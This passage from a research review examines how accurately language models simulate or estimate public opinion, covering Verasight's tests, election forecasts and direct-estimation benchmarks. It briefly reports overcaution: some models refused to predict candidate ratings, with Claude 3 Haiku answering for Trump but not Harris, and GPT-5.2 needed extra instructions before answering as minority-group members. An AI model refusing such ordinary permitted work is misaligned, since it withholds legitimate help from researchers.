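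Chapekis and colleagues also examined topical questions, the twins' certainty and factual knowledge, and differences between AI models. Verasight has worked on some of the same problems since August 2025, and its reports show that the errors can be large.

### Verasight's first tests

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, turned each respondent in a June 2025 survey of 1,500 American adults into a persona with their age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. Several OpenAI models then predicted each person's most likely answer. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was the most accurate. It did better than GPT-5, which came out shortly before Morris published.

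Even the best model underestimated Donald Trump's popularity, predicting 39% approval and 60% disapproval, compared with 42% and 55% in the survey. Almost none of its simulated respondents said "don't know", while 3% of the real ones did. It also predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump, though individual errors like these partly cancel out in the overall percentages.

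The errors cancel out less within groups, where the average error was 8 points. The model estimated that 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, when the real figure was 70%. For the smallest groups the error reached 30 points, but much of that could be chance, because a group that makes up 1% of this sample has only 15 members and a margin of error of about 25 points.

Morris also asked about a proposal to limit cities' power to pass zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. The proposal was less familiar and did not divide people neatly by party.

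| Answer | Real share (%) | Model's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28 | 59 |
| Keep them unchanged | 43 | 41 |
| Don't know | 29 | 0 |

The model misidentified the most common answer and assigned 31% of the public to the wrong answer. The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of this error. Among people who had an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, 20 points below the model's figure. A politician who trusted the simulation would have thought most of the public supported the proposal, when fewer than three in ten did and about as many had no view.

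In a second report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) tried to improve the results by giving the model two more details about each person: whether they had voted in 2024, according to official records, and what they thought of Trump's tariffs. They also switched to GPT-5 and instructed it to reason step by step. One version came within a point of the survey on voting intention for Congress but was the least accurate on Trump's approval. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them legal status, GPT-5 was off by 11.3 points. That question had only two answers, so the gap between them was off by nearly 23 points.

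Morris and colleagues conclude that more information and newer models can reduce accuracy. The evidence for this is thin. They compared four versions on only three questions, and a survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so some of the differences between versions could be noise in the survey. As they point out, though, a researcher without a survey to compare against can't tell which version is accurate, and success on one question doesn't show that a version will succeed on the next.

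### Questions about everyday life

Companies buy surveys mostly to learn about customers, and models seem to estimate customers' opinions less accurately than voters'. For its third report, *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Verasight compared simulated answers with interviews of 1,519 people about subjects such as coffee brands. The simulated answers were much less accurate than those on politics, according to the next report.

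For that fourth report, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions. It asked 2,000 adults those questions in December 2025 and used GPT-5.2 to simulate the same people's answers. The model had to be given extra instructions before it would give opinions as members of minority groups. Its estimates were off by an average of 14.5 points, with the smallest average error on politics (12.1) and the largest on health care (23.4).

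The errors are more serious than these averages suggest, because the questions had many answers. The 52 questions had 305 answers in total, or nearly six each, so an average miss of 14.5 points per answer means that the model put about 43% of people under the wrong answer.

In Verasight's question-by-question tables, for example, all the simulated respondents said a degree is "somewhat important" in today's job market. Among real people, 43% gave that answer and 20% called a degree extremely important. The model put 58% of people under the wrong answer, whereas dividing them equally among the five answers would have misplaced about 26%.

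Another question was how often people had found it easy to get the health care they needed. The table gives the share who said "usually" or "always".

| Household income | Real people (%) | Model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73 | 0 |
| Over $150,000 | 84 | 96 |

The model correctly predicted that richer people find it easier, but it estimated a gap of 96 points when the actual gap was 11. It seems to have predicted answers as if income determined them, although most people in both groups report little trouble.

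The results were most accurate on questions that divide the parties. The average error was 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests and 3.8 points on interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park. It was around 30 points on people's experience of inadequate medical care and on whether employers respect online degrees. The personas included each person's 2024 vote, which helps a lot in predicting answers on the first two subjects but very little on the others.

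Morris and Leff also report that the model's distributions are too even, based on a regression in which each extra point of real support for an answer went with only 0.82 points of simulated support. The tables contradict this interpretation. On the question about degrees, one answer received all of the simulated support. A slope below 1 means that popular answers come out less popular on average, which can also happen when a model assigns nearly everyone to the wrong answer.

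The model did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. The model chose 27 of the 77 possible answers less than 1% of the time, though more than 5% of real people chose each of them. In one case, 40% of people picked an answer that the model never chose.

### A pipeline built to be as strong as possible

The earlier simulations could be criticised as crude, so Verasight designed THESEUS, a system published in June 2026, to give the method its best chance. It starts with 1,000 real but anonymous records from a large Census Bureau survey, which give the simulated public a realistic mix of ages, races, incomes and places. Because those records contain nothing about politics, Verasight used about 15,000 of its earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.

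GPT-5.4 then received each profile and gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions, instead of picking one answer per question. A profile with a 65% chance of approving of Trump counted as 0.65 of an approval, which preserved some of the disagreement among similar people. Finally, Verasight weighted the results as it would a survey.

The average miss was 6.6 points. The table shows 11 of the 16 questions. Its last column converts each average miss into a total variation distance, which is fairer for comparing questions with different numbers of answers.

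| Question | Answers offered | Average miss (points) | People under the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Trump's approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of tax money | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| High-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
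| Higher taxes on companies and high incomes | 6 | 6.1 | 18 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Voting for a new party | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
| How much people had heard about the strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |

The first two results are impressive. In a random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone would produce an average miss of about 1 point on Trump's approval. Real polls have other errors that roughly double this, so THESEUS did about as well as a second poll. But as Verasight points out, plenty of polls already cover these questions.

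Results on the other subjects were mixed. The model was far off on Venezuela, where the question described the American airstrikes and the capture of President Maduro but left the model to estimate how closely people had followed the news. It did far better on the Iran operation, probably because opinions about that follow party lines. Recency can't fully explain the errors, because the model was also far off on statehood for Washington, a much older subject.

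Step-by-step reasoning helped most, reducing the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, which suggests that the two make many of the same errors. Adding current news to the prompt made most results worse. The news briefing included an estimate of national opinion, and the simulated people tended to adopt it as their own view, which made their views much less varied.

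The researchers also corrected some errors by hand. They specified in the prompt how often people should say "don't know", such as 2% to 5% of the time on presidential approval and 18% to 35% on obscure policies. This may well make the results more realistic, but those rates came from the pollsters rather than the model.

Verasight attributes 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to its predictions of people's politics and the remaining 3.0 to the language model, but the error can't be split by subtraction. The 3.6 points measure errors in predicted traits such as party and past vote, which may affect an answer a lot or hardly at all, and errors from the two stages can also cancel out. Better profiles would probably help, but these figures don't show by how much.

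THESEUS also depends on real surveys more than it appears to. The 15,000 interviews that supplied the political profiles also supplied the real answers for the comparison. The model had no access to those answers, but its simulated public had the same political make-up as the people whose answers it was meant to match. A buyer would pay about $65,000 to $70,000 for that many interviews on Verasight's panel. A company that already owns the interviews can run more simulated polls cheaply, but the profiles go out of date as people change their minds.

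Unlike Pew's twins, THESEUS made Democrats and Republicans too similar. The difference probably depends on whether a model has to pick one answer for each person or can assign probabilities to several.

### Remembering polls and predicting opinion

A model could estimate Trump's approval well in two ways. It could stay close to the usual figure, since pollsters have published thousands of results on that question. It could also know how people of each party and background tend to feel about him and combine those views correctly. This knowledge would also help with a new question or a changed electorate, while a remembered figure becomes inaccurate once opinion moves.

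The THESEUS results can't fully separate remembering polls from understanding the public. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in approval of Trump and in voting intention for Congress, and the model received all three for every simulated person. It could have done well without remembering any polls and with little understanding of the public beyond the fact that Republicans like Trump and Democrats don't.

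Past elections are even weaker tests. Morris mentions a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which a model reproduced the 2020 presidential results by state with a correlation above 0.9. Those results could have been in the model's training data. Even if they weren't, the correlation would not be very impressive, because the order of the states changes little from one election to the next. A forecast that was ten points too Republican in every state would correlate perfectly with the actual results but get many winners wrong.

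Questions about events after a model's training are a better test, but the model may still have access to newer information. If it can search the web, it may find a poll on the subject, and its developers may have updated it with newer text. The safest method is to save the model's estimates before interviewing begins for a poll or before the vote in an election.

### The 2026 Senate elections

Verasight tested language model forecasts against the results of 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes the forecasts, which the team froze five weeks before Election Day. For each state, they drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, each with an estimate of how many people share it. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026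 party identification figures. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

The researchers compared how closely the forecasts and polling averages from the same day matched the preliminary vote count on November 5. They measured the error in the margin, which is the lead of one party's candidate over the other's. Missing the margin by 8 points usually means missing each candidate's share by about 4. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives large misses extra weight.

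| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error left after removing that lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row can be calculated from the first two, because the squared root-mean-square error is the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors around it. For the synthetic forecast, this gives √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods comes from the synthetic forecast's larger Republican lean. With that lean removed, the synthetic forecast's error was less than a point larger than the polls' error.

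The 14 races provide much less evidence than 14 independent ones would, because a forecast that underestimates Democrats nationally will tend to underestimate them in every state. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, n races provide as much information about the average error as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, 14 races are equivalent to 14/7.5, or about two. The comparison between the methods is more reliable, since both forecast the same races and an unexpected swing would hurt both. Still, a similar test in another year could easily reverse the 1.9-point gap between them, and they differ by only one race in how many winners they predicted correctly.

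The result counts against any claim that synthetic polls already match real ones. Elections should suit the method, because votes follow party closely and the models' training data includes a lot of text about elections. The forecast also relied on real survey data, Pew's figures for party identification.

The lean was probably larger because the simulated electorate started from 2024, when Trump won. The forecast was least accurate for young people, independents who lean towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. Past votes and party are weak predictors of how these people will vote, so the model would have trouble anticipating a shift among them. To show that it adds something, a language model would at least have to forecast more accurately than a baseline of each state's 2024 result plus the national swing in the polls.

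Verasight also compared the simulated groups with CNN's poll of voters. The correlation was 0.79, so the model was generally right about which groups leaned towards which party, but it made the differences between groups too small. Correlation doesn't measure the size of those differences. If Democrats lead by 30 points among the young and trail by 10 among the old, a model that halves both figures has a perfect correlation but shows a gap of 20 points instead of 40.

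Election forecasts also depend on turnout. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, explains that surveys capture candidate preferences fairly accurately but struggle to predict who will vote, partly because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. The problem is worse in midterms, when turnout is often lower. A model could therefore estimate opinion well and still miss the result, or predict the result correctly because its errors on turnout and opinion cancel out. Verasight has a more direct test of opinion under way, for which it generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, which had not published its results.

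### A House estimate that erred the other way

The simulated voters in a second study of the midterms were too Democratic. In *Polling Without People*, published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) estimated the results of the House elections. They gave each persona an invented biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. They then had the model work through the stages that psychologists think people go through when answering a survey question. The team estimated how each type of person would vote and weighted the types by how common they were to produce national and district figures.

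Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation and by 8.7 in the polling average. The richer personas gave Democrats a larger lead than personas with only demographic traits. Jonaitis and colleagues describe this as a change in the right direction because the polls also showed Democrats ahead, but the resulting lead was much too large. The true error may be somewhat smaller than 10 points, since the comparison is with polls rather than the election result, and final polls generally understated the Democrats.

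Personas that formed their judgements from the news were more Democratic than personas without news, though the uncertainty was large. The extra detail may have given the model's political bias more opportunities to affect the results. Jonaitis and colleagues call leftward bias a persistent problem and do not claim to have established how accurate the method is. The study covers one weekly wave, so it can't show whether the estimates would have followed changes in opinion.

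Verasight's Senate forecast and this one covered the same election day and erred in opposite directions. Polling averages also err in different directions from year to year, but these two simulations did so in the same year. Users therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that models always lean too far left. The direction of the error depends on the simulation's design, including which past results the personas have to match and how much news they receive.

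### Companies' accuracy claims

Businesses already sell simulated respondents, and the pollster Gallup announced in 2026 that it was researching the technology, according to Verasight. Sellers often report much better results than those in the tests above. StatSocial, a company that builds digital twins from people's online behaviour, claims an average error of 3.3 points over more than 40 studies in *The proof behind the panel* (2026). It gives errors of 1 to 3 points for randomly recruited panels and 5 to 6 points for opt-in panels.

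StatSocial says in its blog post *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* that the 3.3-point error comes from its "core behavioral surveys" on topics such as media, shopping and sports. Only 19 of its 40 or so surveys (48%) had an error under 5 points, so 3.3 points is not the typical result across all of them. Even a typical error would be hard to judge without the number of answers per question.

StatSocial also advertises that its twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote. The twins gave Donald Trump 49.2% and Kamala Harris 49.1%, compared with 49.9% and 48.4% in the company's figures for the actual result. Both estimates are close, but together they show a virtual tie when Trump led by 1.5 points. The larger problem is that the company gives no date for the estimate. If it was produced after the election, the model may have had access to the result, and the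 developers could have adjusted the system to match it.

StatSocial's benchmarks raise the same doubt, because they come from published sources such as Pew, Gallup and the Census. None of this shows that its claims are false. StatSocial says it uses real individuals' behaviour, which might predict shopping or media habits better than a short persona does. Verasight's poor results on consumer questions came from a different kind of simulation, so they don't settle how well StatSocial's method works.

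Getting the same result repeatedly would not show that a company's synthetic samples are accurate either. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of real people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could match one another very closely without matching the human answers equally well.

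A seller could make its claims checkable at little cost. It could deposit its estimates for a set of forthcoming polls with an outside party before the interviews begin, along with the version of the model and any sources the model can search. Afterwards it would publish every result, including the failures, because a company that runs 40 tests could otherwise advertise only the few that went well. It would report each result with the question wording, the error for the main groups and the score of a simple alternative, such as the most recent published poll. Ideally someone else would pick the questions and include some that nobody has asked before, because customers have no cheaper source for those.

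## Asking a model directly for the percentages

In direct estimation, a researcher asks the model for the percentages themselves instead of simulating people one at a time. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt asked the model to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll would say their opinion of Kamala Harris was favourable, what percentage would say unfavourable, and what percentage would skip the question. On 23 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable and 7% skipping. It added that these figures assumed a slight improvement on polls at the time and that events could change them.

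Asking a chatbot what most Americans think of a politician is much like asking it for the percentages. The chatbot may reply with "most" or "about half" instead of a figure for every answer, but it is still describing the population rather than answering as one of its members. Tests of direct estimation are therefore a better guide than silicon samples to what people learn about public opinion from chatbots.

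### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues built their 2024 benchmark to test how much a model's accuracy depends on how a researcher asks. One part has 100 Pew questions on which American groups often disagree, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people. Another has 100 international survey questions on which countries differ widely. For the third part, the team asked 346 people how likely they were to read each of 26 books from a list of 235. Taste in books is less closely tied to politics than opinions on the survey questions, and because the data were new, models could not have learned the answers from a published poll.

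The team put these questions to five models. Some prompts named no group, some told the model to answer as a group such as Democrats, and some also supplied that group's real answers to five similar questions. The team took the model's estimate from the probabilities it gave each answer letter, from a run of 30 letters representing 30 people's answers, or from percentages it stated. The table gives the total variation distance between the estimates and the real answers, averaged over the three sets of questions and the two kinds of prompt that named a group.

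| Model | Stated percentages | Run of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model was most accurate when it stated percentages. Compared with that method, writing out 30 answers raised the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 and by 44% for Claude Opus. The probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters were less accurate than giving every answer an equal share, which requires no knowledge of public opinion and scored 0.363. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it.

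Part of that increase may arise because the model gives only 30 answers. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If this error were independent of the model's own, it would raise GPT-4's 0.229 to about √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.256, which is more than half of the increase to 0.278. For Claude Opus, it would explain only a little over a quarter of the increase, which leaves a real weakness in sampling.

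Later studies have mostly found the same. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found stated distributions more accurate than simulated ones for most general-purpose models. The exceptions were models trained specifically on human behaviour. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second at simulation and last at stating percentages. The probabilities a model assigns to answer letters also leave out a lot of what it has learned. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* estimated opinions from models' internal calculations and matched human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' next-token outputs did. It traced the loss to the final step, which turns those calculations into probabilities for words.

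Direct estimation may be more accurate because it uses percentages, rather than because it leaves out the simulated people. Doudkin (2026) tested this in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, using questions that let people tick several answers. When simulated respondents ticked answers, the results missed the real shares by 12.4 percentage points on average, while direct estimates missed by 6.3. But when each simulated respondent gave a probability for every answer, the error fell to 5.3 points, after an adjustment for a question that limited people to two answers. Verasight's THESEUS system used similar probabilities for each person. Asking once about the whole population is about as accurate, though, and takes much less computation.

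### How well people guess

In Meister and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4's error on the Pew and book questions was 0.204 when it stated percentages and 0.237 when it wrote out a series of answers, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers. The models tested date from 2024, but the crowd workers' error is still a useful measure of how well people do the same task.

The benchmark's published averages imply that guessing equal shares for every answer would have scored about 0.30 on these two sets of questions. People did poorly, reducing that error by only about a sixth, while GPT-4 reduced it by about a third. Some error was unavoidable because each group supplied only about 18 ratings per book. By chance alone, the answers of 18 people would typically differ from their group's true opinion by about 0.16. This noise affected the human and model scores alike, so GPT-4's real advantage was probably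 larger than the scores suggest.

Meister and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people are poor at predicting the opinions of the opposing party and misjudge how polarised the parties are. In their own study, crowd workers who had no real answers to guide them had only slightly higher error on the Pew questions for other groups (0.322) than for groups they belonged to (0.297), and the difference was not statistically significant. But this comparison combined party with gender and race, and 73% of the workers were Democrats, so it was a weak test of how well each party understands the other.

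Matching the guesses of four strangers is a low bar for a tool that people might consult instead of a poll, because a wrong belief about what the majority thinks can affect how people behave. Newer models probably do much better than people. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's error on Pew's economic questions was 0.142, about half the 0.271 that results from giving every answer an equal share, but they did not test people on those questions.

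### American policy opinions by group

The benchmark's 0.204 is an average over very different groups and subjects. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) looked more closely at how errors vary by group and question. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 Americans, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, GPT-4o mini stated the percentages in a single reply. In a separate test, it answered 20 times as a random member of the group, with a one-sentence reason each time.

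The stated percentages were closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals' answers in 77% of cases, measured by Wasserstein distance. Their average answer was off by 14.7% of the length of the scale, compared with about 25% for the simulated individuals. On a yes-or-no question, an error of 14.7% means missing the level of support by nearly 15 points, which is too much for most uses of a poll. Gong and colleagues also report an average Wasserstein distance of 0.090. This figure must use a different scale, because on the same scale the distance can't be smaller than the difference between the averages.

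Ideology affected accuracy more than race or gender did. The table compares the error in each group's average answer with the error for moderates, after adjusting for differences between questions.

| Group | Extra error compared with moderates (% of the scale) |
|---|---|
| Very liberal | 1.3 |
| Liberal | 0.8 |
| Conservative | 4.6 |
| Very conservative | 6.5 |

Simulated respondents are often least accurate about Republicans, and this result suggests that asking for percentages directly doesn't remove the problem. But the study tested only one small model, and larger models may estimate conservatives' opinions more accurately.

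Gong and colleagues suggest that the model did better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender, but the evidence on topics is less direct. They converted the wording of each question into 100 numbers, found which numbers went with smaller errors, and checked which topics had high values on those numbers. They did not compare the average error for each topic, so the analysis is only weak evidence that the model did better on these, though it would make sense for a model to do better on subjects that Americans argue about constantly.

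The survey's data came out in March 2023, and the model's training data ran until October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data included results for their exact groups, but they can't rule it out.

### Newer models on polls taken after their training

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, avoided this problem by collecting 250 questions from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all the tested models had finished training. They also used 961 questions from older surveys. Sixteen models answered without web search, and all but the three smallest stated percentages.

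The team measured accuracy by the size of the random sample that would have done equally well. For a group of questions, a model is worth

r = V / G

respondents. G is the model's average squared error, added up over the answers to a question. V is the average of Σ p(1 − p), where p is the real share for each answer, and it measures how much one randomly chosen person's answer varies. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, so a model whose error equals V/30 is worth 30 people.

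| | Older surveys | New polls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |

If 60% of the public support a policy and 40% oppose it, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A sample of 49 people would typically be off by √(0.48/(2 × 49)), or about 7 percentage points, on each share. A sample of 1,000 would be off by about 1.5 points. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the test, is therefore much better than an uninformed guess but much worse than an ordinary poll. The models scored higher on the new polls mainly because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate.

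For groups within the American public, the best model's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 27 members of the group. Assuming that every group matched the poll's actual result for the whole public was less accurate, equivalent to polling 15 members. But this assumption was more accurate than the model for groups that hardly differ from the public as a whole. For men and women, it was equivalent to polling 179 members, compared with 34 for the best model.

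Simulating people did not improve on the stated percentages here either. When Bang and colleagues averaged the answers of 16 personas, the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's estimates on the older surveys fell from 23.2 respondents to 22.0, and the worth of GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 20.3 to 16.0.

### Consensus, extremes and even splits

Direct estimation largely avoids the false consensus that is common in silicon samples. In Gong and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.42 too low on average. An evenly split yes-or-no question has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the simulated groups were often nearly or completely unanimous. The standard deviation implied by the directly stated percentages was 0.04 too high.

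On a yes-or-no question, too much spread means the estimate is too close to an even split. An excess of 0.04 would turn 90% support into about 87%. The excess was clearest when a group agreed, and in some of those cases simulating individuals gave a better estimate. On questions with four or five answers, extra spread can also mean the estimate puts too many people at the extremes. Gong and colleagues tried telling the model that a distribution need not be symmetrical or include every answer. This did not improve the spread and made the average answer slightly less accurate.

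Newer models show no strong tendency to overstate either agreement or division. Bang and colleagues applied a standard correction that could make all of a model's distributions flatter or all of them more concentrated, and used other surveys to set its strength. If a model regularly overstated agreement or division, the correction should have helped a lot. It hardly changed the results for the GPT and Claude models, and it slightly lowered Claude Fable 5.2's worth, from 23.2 to 21.7. This doesn't rule out a model overstating agreement on some questions and understating it on others, because a single correction would not fix errors in opposite directions.

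An estimate can also have a realistic spread but the wrong centre. In Meister and colleagues' book questions, the models greatly overestimated how likely Democrats were to read the books. On average, they estimated that 25% of Democrats were very likely to read a given book and 13% very unlikely, while the real figures were 12% and 33%. Showing the models five real distributions made this error much smaller.

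### Telling good estimates from bad ones

Large errors are concentrated in a few questions. On the older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2's estimate for the median question was as accurate as a sample of 59 respondents, but the tenth of questions with the largest errors accounted for 51% of its total squared error.

Gong and colleagues found that a statistical model could partly predict the error in GPT-4o mini's estimates from the wording of the question and the group. On questions it had not seen, it explained 53% of the variation in Wasserstein distance but only 27% of the variation in how far off the average answer was. The same approach failed completely for simulated individuals. These figures are imprecise because the study had only 84 questions. The statistical model was also trained on GPT-4o mini's past errors, so the result doesn't show that a language model can recognise its own poor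 estimates. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Bang and colleagues asked the language models how confident they were.

Asking the same model again is a weak check on its estimates. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the errors from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, so a wrong answer usually came back almost unchanged. Asking a different model is only a little better. When Claude Fable 5.2 missed a share by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The two models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the real results, probably because both companies' models learned from similar text.

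A user can still estimate a rough margin of error from the model's past performance. Bang and colleagues treated Claude Fable 5.2's answers to the older surveys as if each were a survey of 23.2 randomly chosen people, and the resulting 95% intervals contained 96% of the real shares. For a share near 50%, that margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/23.2), or about 20 points either way. A chatbot's "about 55%" would therefore mean roughly 35% to 75%, a wider range than most readers would assume. The margin is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show which estimates are furthest off.

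### Recalling, inferring and looking up

A model may give an accurate percentage by recalling a poll, by inferring the figure or, if it can search the web, by finding a poll there. Readers can't tell which from the figure alone, but its reliability depends on where it came from.

There are strong signs that models recall the results of some well-known surveys. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and heavily cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Recalling earlier polls can also help models estimate the results of new ones. In five weekly polls from autumn 2026, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared more than once and 28 on questions that appeared only once. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because repeated questions, such as those on presidential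 approval, may also be easier to infer.

Asking a model whether it remembers a poll reveals little about whether the poll influenced its estimate. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey and told them to answer only if they genuinely recalled the results. Each question was asked ten times, and the models said every time that they did not recall the results. Doudkin's models also declined such requests, but he points out that a remembered figure could still influence an estimate. A model can learn that support for a policy is usually around 60% without being able to reproduce any particular table.

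To test inference, a researcher needs unpublished results. Doudkin calculated some from the raw data of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, for three narrow groups defined by four demographic traits each. Neither direct estimates nor simulated respondents were more accurate than using the national figures for these groups, which gave an average error of 7 points. Three groups are too few for a general conclusion, but a model would be most useful for this kind of question. The weekly questions that appeared only once are a broader test. An estimate worth 28 respondents typically misses by about 9 points on a question with a 60–40 split.

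When a recent poll exists, looking it up is much more accurate than asking a model. Bang and colleagues found 44 weekly questions with an earlier result, usually from about 12 days before. The earlier results were as accurate as a sample of 286 respondents, while the models' estimates were as accurate as samples of between 18 and 86. Much older polls can also be useful. On the General Social Survey, results from 2016 and 2018 predicted those from 2021 and 2022 as accurately as a sample of 75 respondents would. This was better than the best model did on the new polls, although the questions were different.

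A system that searches for polls can find the right one and still misreport it. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that search for sources and write reports, includes the claim that only 27% of Americans believe AI has a positive effect on science and medicine. The evaluation marked this as wrong because it found a Pew survey in which 44% of the public expected a positive effect on health care. A search system can also pick a poll with different wording, an old date or an unrepresentative sample. But if it links to the poll, a reader can check for these problems, which is impossible with a percentage that the model has recalled or inferred.

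### Tests of the chatbots people use

No published study appears to have measured how accurately the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answer questions about public opinion. Tests on related subjects give some reason for caution, though they don't measure how often a chatbot misstates what most people think. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters, though their accuracy was improving.

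Parikh and colleagues studied the 2024 campaign using almost daily answers from models, most of them reached through programming interfaces and some with web search. On average, each of the nine set-ups that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prediction of 42% on 23 September was unusually low. Predictions for Donald Trump were mostly off by 5 to 10 points, some too high and others too low. Versions with web search were not consistently more accurate, even though recent polls were easy to find.

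The comparison is flawed because the prompt asked what voters would say in an exit poll after the election, while the five benchmark polls ran between July and October, and three of them covered all adults rather than just voters. These differences could explain a few points of error, but not a prediction of 80% when the public was almost evenly divided. Today's chatbots use newer models and may search more effectively, so these figures are a poor guide to their accuracy.

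Parikh and colleagues also found that some models refused to answer, possibly because their developers wanted to avoid spreading misleading election predictions. Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict Harris's ratings but predicted Trump's. Excluding refusals could raise or lower the average error, because the models that refused might have been more or less accurate than those that answered.

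## Experiments on why answers bunch together and groups are pushed apart

Simulated respondents often give answers that are too similar, and the differences between simulated groups are often too large. Comparisons with polls reveal these errors but rarely their cause, because studies differ in their models, personas, questions and methods of collecting answers. Experiments that change one of these at a time are more informative. They suggest that post-training is a major reason answers bunch together, and bunching can itself push groups apart. They explain less well why some simulations instead make groups too similar.

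### The same models before and after post-training

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of three models: Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 32 billion. The 59 questions, each with four possible answers, came from a Pew survey on economics from September 2019. The models estimated the opinions of seven populations: the whole public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with upper incomes. Each model used both emulation, with 100 written replies per question, and direct estimation. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the seven populations.

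| Model | Emulation | Direct estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

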